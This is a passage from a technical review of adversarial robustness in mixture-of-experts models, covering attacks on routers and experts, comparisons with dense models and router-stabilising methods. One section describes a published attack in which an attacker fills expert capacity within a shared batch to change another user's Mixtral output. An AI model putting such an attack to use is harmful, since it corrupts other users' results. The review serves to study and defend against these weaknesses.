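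The table shows the accuracy of models with ordinary training after each attack. Clean accuracy was 92.14% on CIFAR-10 and 82.05% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Data | Method | Aimed at whole model | Aimed at experts | Aimed at router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 52.54% | 3.11% | 54.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 14.25% | 2.95% | 55.20% |
| TinyImageNet | PGD | 34.53% | 29.21% | 59.00% |
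| TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | 14.24% | 26.11% | 58.95% |

The expert attack did far more damage than the router attack, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the experts are the weak part. The CIFAR-10 results also fail the consistency check. Since the perturbed inputs from the expert attack stay within the same limit and are fed to the whole model, the model's true robust accuracy is at most about 3%. PGD on the whole model overstated it by at least 49 points, and AutoAttack by at least 11. PGD's figure of 52.54% should have looked suspicious anyway, because PGD reduced the accuracy of the undefended convolutional models of both Xiao and colleagues and Zhang, Cai and colleagues to 0%.

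Routing may explain the failure. PGD on the whole model starts by attacking the selected expert, but when the router switches experts, the attack has to start again on the new one. The expert attack holds the routing fixed, so it avoids this problem. However, when Zhang, Xu and colleagues constructed the perturbation using a soft surrogate that blends all four experts, accuracy fell only from 52.54% to 46.02%, which recovers less than 7 of the 49 missing points. Either the blend was a poor substitute for a single expert, or something other than the hard selection made the gradients uninformative.

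The router's apparent strength is doubtful for the same reason. If the selected expert has weight 1, an attack that differentiates through the routing weights gets no gradient from the router. The router may resist such an attack only because the attack has no router gradient to follow. The attack still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 37 points, but without the share of images that changed experts or a comparison with random noise, we can't tell how much of this drop came from changes in routing.

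Zhang, Xu and colleagues then tried to make the experts more robust. They noticed that accuracy dropped suddenly during ordinary adversarial training, by more than 20 points on clean images and 10 on attacked ones, and attributed this to the router switching to experts that had not become robust. Their method, robust training with experts' robustification (RT-ER), adds a term for the expert with the second-highest routing weight:

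loss = cross-entropy(F(x + δ), y) + β · KL(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x)).

F is the whole model and f₂ is the second-ranked expert. The KL divergence penalises changes in that expert's output under attack, so training makes the most likely replacement for the top-ranked expert more stable. The term does not penalise differences between the two experts' outputs, so those differences can remain large.

With one selected expert, RT-ER raised accuracy under PGD from 53.74% to 69.09%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.08% to 77.81%. With two, accuracy under PGD rose from 54.65% to 70.05%. The one-expert model was almost as accurate under the soft surrogate attack (68.96%) as under PGD, but its accuracy fell to 54.36% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.17% for AdvMoE in the same tests. RT-ER's lead over AdvMoE is about 10 points under both PGD and AutoAttack, so it is probably real, even though the PGD figures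 overstate robustness.

RT-ER may not work for the reason its designers give. If the harm came from switching to a weak second expert, RT-ER should make a router attack reduce accuracy less. Instead, the attack lowered accuracy by 5.5 points from the clean level after RT-ER, compared with 0.2 before. Perhaps the extra term mainly gives a second expert adversarial training on each image, which would make all the experts more robust whether or not the router switches.

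The same paper combines an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with an RT-ER model by taking a weighted average of their outputs, and trains the two jointly. With a weight of 0.7 on the robust model, the pair reached 92.29% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 54.55% under AutoAttack, but only 45.55% when AutoAttack targeted the ordinary model alone. The higher AutoAttack figure is therefore again too favourable, and it makes the pair appear to avoid most of the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The paper's robustness guarantee doesn't cover top-1 routers, because it assumes that the routing weights have a finite Lipschitz constant, and theirs do not.

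### Stronger attacks on the router of a video model

*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that standard attacks underestimate the router's weakness. The paper's model sends each video clip to one of four networks, which identifies the action in it. After adversarial training, the model's accuracy on unattacked clips was only about 49%.

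Their stronger router attack differs from PGD in three ways. It uses a cross-entropy loss that pushes the router away from its original choice. It adds the ratio of the squared change in the router's output to the squared change in the input, which favours directions in which the router is most sensitive. And it adapts the step size to each video frame. A guided version also pushes the clip towards the expert that the router ranked lowest on the clean clip. The joint attacks add these router losses to an attack on the whole model. With pixel changes of at most 8/255, the results were:

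| Attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| PGD on the router | 42.20% |
| Stronger router attack | 23.52% |
| Guided router attack | 18.13% |
| PGD on the whole model | 22.09% |
| Stronger attack on the whole model | 15.05% |
| Joint attack, unguided | 7.03% |
| Joint attack, guided | 4.95% |

The stronger attack on the router cut accuracy by nearly 19 points more than PGD, which alone would have suggested that the router was fairly robust. PGD on the whole model also overstated robustness, by at least 17 points. In the last four rows, the sensitivity term and the adaptive steps account for about 7 of those points, the router loss for 8 and the guidance for 2. The 8 points from the router loss are the clearest sign that the ordinary loss lacked information about the routing.

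AutoAttack did not reveal the problem. In a second set of tests on the same type of model, accuracy was 21.43% under AutoAttack and 6.15% under the guided joint attack. However, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 19.23%, and it is odd for AutoAttack to be weaker than PGD, so its adaptation to video may not have worked well. The tests also show that transferred attacks can reveal little about a model's weakness. Perturbations from the guided joint attack left 20% accuracy on the model they were made for, but 82% on a model with a different type of expert.

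Two results suggest that weak experts caused most of the damage. Steering clips to the lowest-ranked expert lowered accuracy by 5 points more than merely changing the selection, so it mattered which expert received the clip. Raising the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 14/255 lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points under the guided router attack, compared with 7.3 for PGD on the whole model. We would expect this if the loss came mostly from using the wrong expert, because a larger perturbation does little further harm once a clip has reached that expert. A continuous router whose scores moved as far would probably have failed on many of the same clips.

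That explanation is a guess until someone measures accuracy on clean clips sent through their lowest-ranked experts. If that accuracy were close to 18%, the weak experts would account for nearly all the damage. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report it, or the share of clips that changed experts.

In every pass through the data, their defence trains the router, the experts that the attack exposes as weak, and then the whole model. It raised accuracy under the guided router attack from 18.24% to 51.87%, 2.4 points below the defended model's clean accuracy. The guided joint attack, which also targets the experts, still reduced accuracy to 33.96%, about 20 points below clean accuracy.

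### When other people's inputs change the route

Capacity limits on experts create a different weakness, which researchers should not confuse with sensitivity at the routing boundary. Systems set these limits to use hardware efficiently, and they apply to a whole batch, which may contain requests from several users. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

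capacity = k · C · (tokens in the batch) / (number of experts),

rounded to a whole number. With C = 1, there is just enough room if the tokens spread evenly. In the common scheme they attack, tokens claim places in the order of the batch. A token that finds its expert full skips that expert, and the layer passes its original vector on.

When each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, an attacker can change another user's output by filling an expert with tokens from the same batch. Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this on Mixtral 8x7B with the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". They limited each expert to 38 of the batch's 96 tokens, placed the prompt last, and controlled the other seven inputs. A random search found inputs that filled one expert and pushed out a token of the prompt. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1, though it had initially given 2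 a probability of only 26%. The attack failed once each expert could take half the batch. Mixtral's default implementation has no limit, so it is not vulnerable.

The attack changes neither the victim's text nor its router scores in the first layer where it loses an expert, so a large routing margin gives no protection. Hayes and colleagues suggest removing or raising the limit, or shuffling the order of the batch, which makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

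Capacity limits can also distort ordinary robustness tests. If a researcher perturbs a whole batch of images at once, one image's perturbation can push another image's patches out of their experts, so a perturbation that works in one batch may fail in another. Switching the limit off during the test avoids this. Testing each image separately also stops images from affecting each other, although the patches of a single image can still compete for places.

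## Comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense models

A mixture-of-experts model has more parameters than a dense model that does the same amount of computation. Researchers can therefore compare it with a dense model that has the same number of parameters or one that does the same amount of computation, but no dense model matches it in both. That choice can decide which model looks more robust.

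### What to hold equal

The size of the advantage depends on the choice of dense network. In AutoAttack tests by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, their AdvMoE model scored 2.9 points higher than a dense network that does about the same computation, but only 0.4 points higher than one with about the same number of parameters.

Most studies compare models that use roughly the same amount of computation, which is useful for someone with a fixed budget for running a model. The mixture-of-experts model then has more parameters, often several times as many, so any robustness that comes from size improves its results.

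Holding total parameters equal removes that advantage, which is why *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* uses this comparison in its theory. But the dense model then applies all those parameters to every input, so it may be more robust because it does more computation.

Researchers can also compare models with the same clean accuracy, but they usually have to enlarge one of the models or train it differently to get a match.

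### Image classifiers under attack

Puigcerver and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind under adversarial attack. They used vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. Their mixture-of-experts version, V-MoE, replaces every second feedforward layer with 32 experts and runs two of them for each patch. They trained all the models on JFT-300M, a private Google image collection, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Computation is given in billions of operations per image.

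| Model | Total parameters | Computation | Clean ImageNet error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 (dense) | 102 million | 8.9 | 19.3% |
| V-MoE-B/32 | 981 million | 12.4 | 17.8% |
| ViT-B++/32 (larger dense) | 194 million | 17.9 | 17.2% |

V-MoE does 39% more computation than the smaller ViT, although the paper describes the two as using the same amount. The larger ViT, built to match V-MoE's accuracy, does 44% more computation than V-MoE. Both dense models have far fewer total parameters than V-MoE.

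Under a 40-step PGD attack, V-MoE made fewer errors than the smaller ViT over a wide range of perturbation sizes, and the larger ViT performed about as well as V-MoE. Each step changed a pixel by a fortieth of the maximum perturbation, so a pixel reached that maximum only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. AutoPGD, which adapts its step size, ranked the models in the same order with 100 steps and was slightly stronger. With a maximum perturbation of 0.001, the smaller ViT's top prediction on JFT-300M was wrong for 74.4% of images under PGD and 75.7% under AutoPGD, compared with 60.7% without an attack.

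These results show that V-MoE is more accurate under attack than the smaller ViT, but not that its robustness gap is smaller. V-MoE was 1.5 points ahead on clean ImageNet images, and both models' errors rose similarly as the attack grew stronger. V-MoE and the larger ViT had nearly equal clean accuracy and roughly equal robustness. Gradient masking may also make V-MoE look more robust than it is, since both attacks rely on gradients. The paper does not report how much results varied between training runs.

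After adversarial fine-tuning on images perturbed by up to 8/255, V-MoE still did better than the smaller ViT over a wide range of attack sizes. Error on clean images had risen to 49.8% for V-MoE and 51.7% for the ViT.

Puigcerver and colleagues also varied the number of experts from 2 to 32, while keeping the number active at two. On JFT-300M, accuracy under attack improved as the number of experts increased to 16. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all models with more than two experts did about equally well.

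The two-expert model is a useful control, although the paper doesn't treat it as one. It runs both experts for every patch, so it has no routing boundary, and it does almost the same amount of computation as the 32-expert model (12.1 against 12.4). On JFT-300M, models that had to select experts were more accurate under attack than the two-expert model. They also had more parameters and were more accurate on clean images, so the comparison shows only that any harm from the jumps was smaller than the benefit of extra experts, not that selection is harmless.

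### Why changed routes did little visible damage

The attacks changed many routes. Puigcerver and colleagues measured the change as one minus the Jaccard similarity between the experts selected before and after an attack, averaged over patches. In the layer they call Layer 1, the highest value was about 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD. With two experts per patch, a value of 0.5 means the attack replaced 38% to 50% of the selected experts and changed the selection for 50% to 75% of patches. The adversarially trained model generally changed its routes less.

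Because V-MoE kept its lead over the smaller ViT despite these changes, they infer that experts produce similar outputs near the boundaries between them. They argue that the experts must differ away from the boundaries, since otherwise V-MoE would be no better than a dense model.

The inference is plausible, but other explanations fit the same results. The swapped experts may have had little weight, later layers may have compensated for the difference, or many of the changes may have occurred in images the model would have misclassified anyway. Comparing accuracy with that of a dense model does not show which explanation is correct, and the paper reports no route replay.

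They also tried to push patches out of full experts by adding the router's load-balancing losses to the attack's objective. This gave the attacker no significant advantage, but they weighted these losses at only 0.005, as in training, so the attack may have optimized only weakly for overloading experts.

### A newer test on convolutional networks

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared dense and mixture-of-experts versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. In most experiments, they replaced one or two blocks near the end of the network with layers of four experts, each with the same architecture as the original block.

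With ordinary training, the mixture-of-experts networks were only modestly more accurate than the dense ones under PGD and AutoPGD attacks. With adversarial training the gains were larger, especially for ResNet-50, and clean accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The best networks ran two experts, which adds computation, and going from one to two consistently improved accuracy under attack. Pavlitska and colleagues also tried several positions for the new layers, two kinds of router and several load-balancing losses, so the best of these variants probably beat the single dense baseline partly by luck.

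Robustness improved with more experts up to about eight, then declined. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that each expert then received too few images to train well. This could explain why the limit was lower than the limit of 16 found on JFT-300M, a far larger dataset.

### Can specialised experts be less sensitive?

Puigcerver and colleagues prove that specialisation can make experts less sensitive than a dense model. Their Theorem 1 concerns linear regression. The dense model fits one weight vector w to all the data, with inputs X and targets y. Expert i fits its own vector wᵢ to its share of the data, Xᵢ and yᵢ. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function is the length of its weight vector, and the theorem states that

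‖w‖² ≥ Σᵢ max(0, ‖wᵢ‖ − ε₁‖Xᵀy‖ − ε₂ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖Xⱼᵀyⱼ‖)².

Here ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far the data depart from an ideal case in which each expert's inputs lie in a subspace orthogonal to the other experts' subspaces. In the ideal case both are zero, and ‖w‖² is at least the sum of the ‖wᵢ‖². If the E experts' weight vectors also have equal length, each expert's Lipschitz constant is at most 1/√E times the dense model's, or about 18% of it for 32 experts.

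A small example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose each input lies on one of two axes, and the correct output is 3x₁ on the first axis and −4x₂ on the second. The dense model fits the vector (3, −4), which has length 5, while the experts' vectors have lengths 3 and 4. At the input (1, 0), the dense model and the first expert both return 3. If a perturbation raises the second coordinate to 0.5, the dense model's output falls to 1, but the first expert still returns 3 because it doesn't use that coordinate.

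This holds only while the input stays with the first expert. Suppose a router selects the expert whose coordinate is larger. When the second coordinate passes 1, the router switches experts and the output jumps from 3 to about −4, a change of about 7. The dense model's output has changed by only 4 at that point. The theorem fixes each input's expert in advance, so it excludes the case in dispute, where a perturbation changes which expert is selected.

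The geometry of the data can also make the dense model more robust. If one expert gets the input 1, another gets −1, and both targets are 1, the experts learn slopes of 1 and −1, while the best single slope is 0. The dense model's output then doesn't change with the input, but its prediction of 0 is wrong for both inputs.

Another theorem in the paper replaces orthogonality with a condition that the experts' tasks differ enough from each other. But disagreement between experts near a boundary raises the limit that Lemma 1 sets on sensitivity. Ideally, experts would specialise on typical inputs and agree wherever the router might switch between them.

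### Sparse selection as a noise filter

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* develops the same mechanism for random noise, with total parameters held equal. In its linear model, the features are divided into blocks, and each input has a signal in only one block but noise in all of them. A dense estimator has to give weight to every block, so it picks up noise from the blocks without a signal, while an expert for the block with the signal uses only that block.

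Suppose there are k equally common blocks with one feature each, the correct output equals the active feature, and the signal has variance s and the noise variance v. The paper's formulas for the expected squared error then reduce to

mixture: sv / (s + v)  dense: sv / (s/k + v).

With two blocks, s = 8 and v = 1, the mixture's error is 0.89 and the dense estimator's is 1.60. The paper's theorem for correct routing covers noise that is stronger at test time than in training. If the noise variance doubles at test time, the mixture's error rises by 0.79 to 1.68 and the dense estimator's by 1.28 to 2.88.

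According to the paper, the mixture has the advantage if the signal variance is more than four times the noise variance, but with many experts that isn't always enough. With 100 blocks, the same doubling of the noise raises the mixture's error by 0.79 and the dense estimator's by only 0.55, so at very high noise the dense estimator would have the lower error. The dense estimator's error rises less because its weights have shrunk to about 7% of the correct value. Even before the noise increases, its error is 7.4, compared with 8 for always answering 0, so a model can have a small robustness gap when it has learned almost nothing.

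Another theorem covers misrouting, in which a disturbance in the wrong block is strong enough to make the router select that block's expert. In the two-block example, if the disturbance is twice as strong as a normal signal and the correct answer still depends on the first block, the mixture's expected squared error is about 34 and the dense estimator's is about 22. The mixture's error would have stayed at 0.89 if the router had kept the right expert. This agrees with the paper's remark that a dense estimator may do better when only two experts are in use.

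The paper's tests on artificial data support the filter mechanism, but several of them give the model the correct expert, so they cannot measure the harm from misrouting. In one of these, the mixture was 70.3% accurate and a dense classifier 60.6%, and the mixture's lead stayed above 9 points when the blocks overlapped heavily.

### Noise inside language models

The same paper also tests the idea on T5-small, a small language model. It trains probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and adds Gaussian noise to those activations at test time. Some probes are groups of linear experts with a router. The others are single linear classifiers with three standard kinds of regularisation. The table shows how much performance drops at the highest noise level, in percentage points.

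| Data | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net | Routed experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 10.8 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 10.3 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 11.6 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| AG News (news topics) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The routed probes lost least on three datasets and most on AG News. But the paper's appendix gives very different figures for the same noise level. There, the lasso probe loses 31.7 points on AG News, and the routed probes lose between 25.8 and 26.9. Without an explanation for this difference, neither set of figures is strong evidence. The appendix also favours the routed probes by reporting their best result over several regularisation strengths.

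A test on T5-base comes closer to isolating the effect of selecting experts. It divides the neurons in the dense model's feedforward layers into 96 experts and runs only some of them for each input, which adds selection to an existing network instead of training a separate, larger one. On film reviews with swapped words or typing errors, a version that ran 40 of the 96 experts had a smaller robustness gap than the dense model and was more accurate on the noisy text. Adding a discontinuous selection step seems to have helped here, but the step also switches off more than half of the neurons in those layers, which may filter out noise. The result therefore again combines any harm from the jumps with any benefit of sparsity.

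### Corrupted photographs

The paper compares a dense ViT-L/16 with a V-MoE-B/16 on the Gaussian-noise images in ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial corruptions.

| Model | Clean | Mild noise | Medium noise | Highest noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/16, 224-pixel images | 84.33% | 80.65% | 74.19% | 46.57% |
| V-MoE-B/16, 384-pixel images | 84.82% | 82.35% | 77.91% | 59.65% |

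Clean accuracy is nearly equal, so V-MoE's 13-point lead at the highest noise level reflects a difference in the robustness gap. The paper attributes this lead to sparse routing and stresses that V-MoE uses only 37% as many active parameters. But V-MoE received larger images, which it cut into 576 patches instead of 196, so its computation per image was about the same as the ViT's. The higher resolution may also have made it easier to recognise objects through the noise. The two models also had different training recipes. A fair test would run both at the same resolution.

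An older study, *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021), compared better-matched models and found much smaller differences. It tested V-MoE and ViT models of several sizes, averaging results over five to eight fine-tuning runs. Each V-MoE ran one of 32 experts per patch in a few of the last layers, and did only 3 to 8% more computation than the ViT of the same size. The table gives error rates, with the robustness gap in percentage points.

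| Size | Clean: V-MoE / ViT | ImageNet-C: V-MoE / ViT | Gap: V-MoE / ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B/32 | 16.9% / 18.7% | 34.7% / 38.0% | 17.8 / 19.4 |
| L/32 | 15.1% / 15.4% | 29.0% / 29.6% | 13.9 / 14.2 |
| L/16 | 12.9% / 13.4% | 25.2% / 26.7% | 12.3 / 13.3 |
| H/14 | 11.8% / 12.0% | 22.4% / 22.5% | 10.6 / 10.5 |

V-MoE has a clear advantage over ViT at B/32, the smallest model size compared, but none at H/14, the largest. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers, the H/14 V-MoE had an error rate of 50.2%, against 47.0% for the ViT.

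The result can also reverse on a different dataset. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the B/32 V-MoE made fewer errors than the ViT on clean images (1.1% against 1.4%) but more on corrupted ones (11.1% against 9.0%). Puigcerver and colleagues, who used the same B/32 size in their attacks, cite this study as showing that mixture-of-experts models are more robust to natural perturbations. That summary is too general because the advantage depended on both model size and the choice of dataset.

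### Language models on harder and rewritten text

In *MoE-RBench*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared three pairs of language models. In each pair, the mixture-of-experts model used about as many active parameters as the dense one, or fewer. They fine-tuned the models on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the models on SNLI-hard, a version without superficial clues to the answer.

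| Model | SNLI | SNLI-hard | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-base (dense) | 90.95% | 80.20% | 10.8 |
| Switch-base | 92.01% | 82.40% | 9.6 |
| Pythia-410M (dense) | 89.17% | 77.44% | 11.7 |
| MoLM-350M-K2 | 90.43% | 81.15% | 9.3 |
| OpenLlama-3B (dense) | 93.14% | 83.33% | 9.8 |
| LlamaMoE-3B-K2 | 92.44% | 83.73% | 8.7 |

The mixture-of-experts model had the smaller gap in every pair. MoLM-350M-K2 also beat Pythia-1.4B, a larger dense model with nearly the same SNLI accuracy (90.11%), by 2.9 points on SNLI-hard, so a difference in clean accuracy is unlikely to explain MoLM's lead. But the models in a pair also differ in other ways. MoLM, for instance, selects among attention heads as well as experts.

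For the adversarial part of the benchmark, the models also trained on ANLI, a set of examples people wrote to fool earlier language models. The mixture-of-experts models beat the dense models by 2.0 to 2.6 points on ANLI, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 points on SNLI. Chen, Zhao and colleagues take the larger lead as a sign that size alone doesn't explain the advantage. However, the models had much more room to improve on ANLI, where they got about half the answers right. Switch-base made 10% fewer errors than T5-base on SNLI but only 4% fewer on ANLI, and the MoLM pair shows the same pattern.

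A third test used film reviews rewritten in other styles, such as tweets, poetry and biblical language. Averaged over ten rewritings, the mixture-of-experts models' gaps were 0.4 to 0.8 points smaller than the dense models'.

None of these tests measures whether a small change to an input causes a large change in the output. SNLI-hard and ANLI contain different examples, and the rewritten reviews can differ from the originals in most of their words. The benchmark is therefore evidence about distribution shift, where the routing boundary may matter little.

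Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that rewriting a review changed many of MoLM's expert selections, mostly in the middle layers, and that stronger rewriting changed more of them. They suggest that flexible routing helps the model adapt. Puigcerver and colleagues instead took changed routes as a sign that experts were partly redundant. If experts are interchangeable, switching between them cannot help the model adapt. Route replay would help decide between these explanations, since it should lower accuracy if the new routes are useful and leave it unchanged if the experts are redundant. Replaying routes on rewritten text would first require matching the tokens of the two versions.

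### What equal robustness can hide

A mixture-of-experts model can be as robust as a dense one even if its routing does some harm, because its extra parameters may compensate. Suppose the extra parameters raise accuracy under attack by 3 points and the jumps caused by routing lower it by 2. The mixture-of-experts model then leads by 1 point, just as it would if the parameters added 1 point and the jumps had no effect. Removing the jumps while keeping the parameters would gain another 2 points in the first case but nothing in the second.

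Pavlitska and colleagues found signs of such a hidden drop in robustness. When they bypassed the router and sent every image to the same expert, some single experts were more robust than the complete model. The load-balancing loss in these models had failed to spread the images evenly, so a few overused experts received most of the adversarial training. Using one fixed expert removes the routing boundaries, but it also avoids the poorly trained experts. The router's choices therefore reduced robustness in these networks, but a continuous router that gave the weak experts substantial weight could have reduced it too.

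## Making top-k routing steadier

Top-k routing does less harm if fewer perturbations cause expert flips or if each flip changes the output less. If either approach closed the robustness gap, there would be no need to remove the discontinuity. Papers on these methods report fewer flips, higher accuracy or a smaller robustness gap, and often call any of these results robustness.

### Training the router on altered copies

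*Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers* (Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pairwise Router Consistency (PRC). PRC makes two altered copies of each training image, matches the patches that show the same part of it, and trains the router to give matching patches similar expert scores. *CR-MoE* earlier found that a top-k model tended to send two altered views of the same patch to different experts.

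If r(x⁽¹⁾) and r(x⁽²⁾) are the router's softmax outputs for a matched pair of patches, the added loss is

L = ‖S − I‖², where S = C Σₓ r(x⁽¹⁾) r(x⁽²⁾)ᵀ.

I is the identity matrix and C is a normalising constant. The entry in row i and column j of S is large when expert i scores highly on the first copies of some patches and expert j scores highly on the second copies of the same patches. The loss pushes the diagonal entries towards 1 and the others towards 0, so each expert should score both copies of a patch similarly, and different experts should score highly on different patches.

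A router could minimize a simpler penalty on the difference between the two outputs by sending every patch to one expert. PRC prevents this by giving that solution a high loss. With two experts, we can choose C so that the loss is 0 when each expert gets half the patches, with full weight on both copies. The loss is then 1 if the router chooses at random on the second copy, and 2 if it sends everything to one expert. It is also about 1 if the router always ranks the experts consistently but gives them weights of only 0.51 and 0.49, so minimizing the loss requires decisive scores as well as consistent ones.

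Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2024) report flip rates for the same method in a Japanese poster, *摂動に対するスパース混合エキスパートモデルの頑健化*. PRC raised the share of matched patches with the same top expert on both copies from 63.0% to 75.8%. The share with the same top two, in either order, rose from 45.4% to 59.0%, so flips for a top-2 router fell from about 55% of patches to 41%. That is a clear improvement, but it was measured on the kind of alteration the router trained on. For Gaussian noise, Kada and colleagues show example pictures of the routing.

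PRC also made the model slightly more accurate. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 75.84% to 76.27% with two experts per patch and from 75.23% to 75.92% with one, with reported spreads of at most 0.04 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains were about 0.9 points. These accuracies were measured on ordinary test images, so they don't show whether the robustness gap changed.

PRC might improve accuracy by giving the router more to learn from, rather than by reducing jumps. Its loss depends on the router's output for every expert, so its gradient also adjusts the scores of experts that didn't run. In a later paper, *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the same group attributes training difficulties to routers getting useful gradients only through the selected experts.

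### Bounding the router's scores

Yang and colleagues blame unstable routing partly on the dot product, the usual way to score experts. For a router input q and an expert with router vector kᵢ, the score is

q · kᵢ = ‖q‖ ‖kᵢ‖ cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between them. An expert can therefore win because its vector is long, even if it points in a rather different direction from the input. Suppose expert A's vector has length 3 and lies at 60° to the input, while expert B's has length 1 and points exactly the same way as the input. A scores 1.5‖q‖ and B only ‖q‖.

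L2R replaces the dot product with a bounded score:

zᵢ = φ(‖q‖) ψ(‖kᵢ‖) cos θᵢ.

With the paper's settings, φ is 1 plus the hyperbolic tangent of the normalised input length, so it never exceeds 2 however long the input is. ψ is 1 + (‖kᵢ‖ − 1)/4, which shrinks the differences in length between experts. A's length of 3 now counts as 1.5, so A scores 0.75φ and loses to B, which scores φ.

Only the compression changed which expert won here. With one vector per expert, the input's length multiplies every score by the same factor under either rule, so it affects the experts' weights but not their ranking. The term "Lipschitz-controlled" can also mislead, because a dot-product score already has a finite Lipschitz constant, ‖kᵢ‖, once training has fixed the router vectors. The paper's limit on the slope of the bounded score is ψ · (|φ′| + φ/‖q‖). This limit grows as the input gets shorter, because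 a tiny change can turn a short vector through a large angle. Yang and colleagues therefore state their bound only for inputs above a minimum length.

L2R also projects the router's input from 2,048 coordinates down to 2 before scoring. To test the parts separately, Yang and colleagues trained versions of OLMoE on 10 billion tokens and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the router inputs. The overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the eight selected experts, and the task score is an average over language benchmarks run without noise.

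| Router | Top expert unchanged | Overlap of top 8 | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary linear router | 97.4% | 0.9679 | 39.6 |
| Linear router, bounded scores | 98.5% | 0.9805 | 41.6 |
| Two coordinates, dot product | 67.3% | 0.8311 | 40.3 |
| Two coordinates, bounded scores | 98.5% | 0.9915 | 41.2 |

The fall to 67% shows only that dot-product scores are fragile in a two-dimensional routing space. The ordinary router kept its top expert for 97% of tokens. Bounded scoring alone cut the estimated share of replaced experts from that router's 1.6% to 1.0%, and the two changes together cut it to 0.4%. The noise was also weak. If the coordinates of the router's input have a typical size of 1, the noise was about 2% as long as the input, roughly half the lowest level Li and Wicker used to test Bayesian routers.

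Yang and colleagues also report that bounded scoring widened the average gap between the top two experts' scores in the two-coordinate router from 0.01 to 0.18. The noise test is better evidence than this wider gap, which proves little by itself because multiplying all the scores by ten would widen it tenfold without preventing any flips.

In these models, steadier routing did not always mean higher accuracy. The two-coordinate dot-product router changed its top expert about 13 times as often as the ordinary router, yet had a slightly higher average task score. The best score, 43.3, came from a version with 16 router vectors per expert, which the noise test did not include. Scores on MMLU, one of the benchmarks in the average, ranged from 22.7% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the language results are weak evidence of quality. On ImageNet, L2R raised the accuracy of a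 small vision transformer from 74.12% to 76.58%. Yang and colleagues don't measure accuracy on perturbed inputs, so their results show fewer flips and better clean accuracy, but not a smaller robustness gap.

### Clusters, neighbours and momentum

Other designs keep top-k selection and come with accuracy figures for damaged text or images, which makes it possible to calculate the gap.

In *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts*, Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2025) treat the tokens that go to one expert as a cluster. Their adaptive clustering router gives more weight to features on which the tokens in a cluster vary little. It identifies a token's cluster from the expert the token used in the previous layer, measures the cluster's average deviation on each feature, and weights the feature by the inverse of that deviation. For example, deviations of 0.1 and 1 on two features give weights of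 about 1.82 and 0.18 after scaling to an average of 1.

For clusters with a normal distribution, they derive the probability that noise sends a token to the wrong one. When the spread σ and the noise σₙ are equal in all directions and the cluster centres are a distance d apart, the formula reduces to

P(wrong expert) = 1 − Φ(d / (2√(σ² + σₙ²))).

With d = 4 and σ = 1, adding noise with σₙ = 1 raises the probability from 2.3% to 7.9%. With d = 6, the same noise raises it from 0.1% to 1.7%. Nielsen and colleagues prove that their weights increase the distance between clusters and conclude that the router makes fewer errors under noise.

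However, the weights also amplify noise. Suppose the standard deviations in the example are also 0.1 and 1, and two cluster centres are 1 apart on each feature. On clean tokens, the weights cut the error rate from 16% to 0.005%. When noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to both features, the error rate is 29% with the weights and 28% without them, so the weights no longer help. They also introduce a new kind of jump, because a flip in one layer abruptly changes the next layer's feature weights and therefore all its scores.

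Nguyen and colleagues' similarity-aware router averages each token's expert probabilities with those of similar tokens before it picks the top k. This could cancel noise that affects tokens independently. As evidence of stability, they report that fewer tokens changed experts between the last two epochs of training. They also prove that, in a limiting case, the probabilities have lower entropy, meaning they are more concentrated. Concentrated probabilities can still lie on a routing boundary. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for three experts have low entropy, but under top-2 routing two experts are exactly tied for second place.

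Teo and Nguyen (2024), in *MomentumSMoE*, leave the router alone and change how the layers combine. An ordinary layer adds the experts' output uₜ to its input xₜ. MomentumSMoE instead computes

pₜ = uₜ + μpₜ₋₁ and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γpₜ,

so each layer also repeats part of what the previous layer added. With the paper's values of μ = 0.7 and γ = 1, a jump J in one layer adds J to the running total there, 0.7J in the next layer and 0.49J in the one after, up to about 3.3J in a very deep model. The rest of each layer's output grows in the same way, so the jump may not become larger in relative terms, but momentum doesn't remove it. The paper's stability proof replaces the layers with a linear approximation, which contains no flips.

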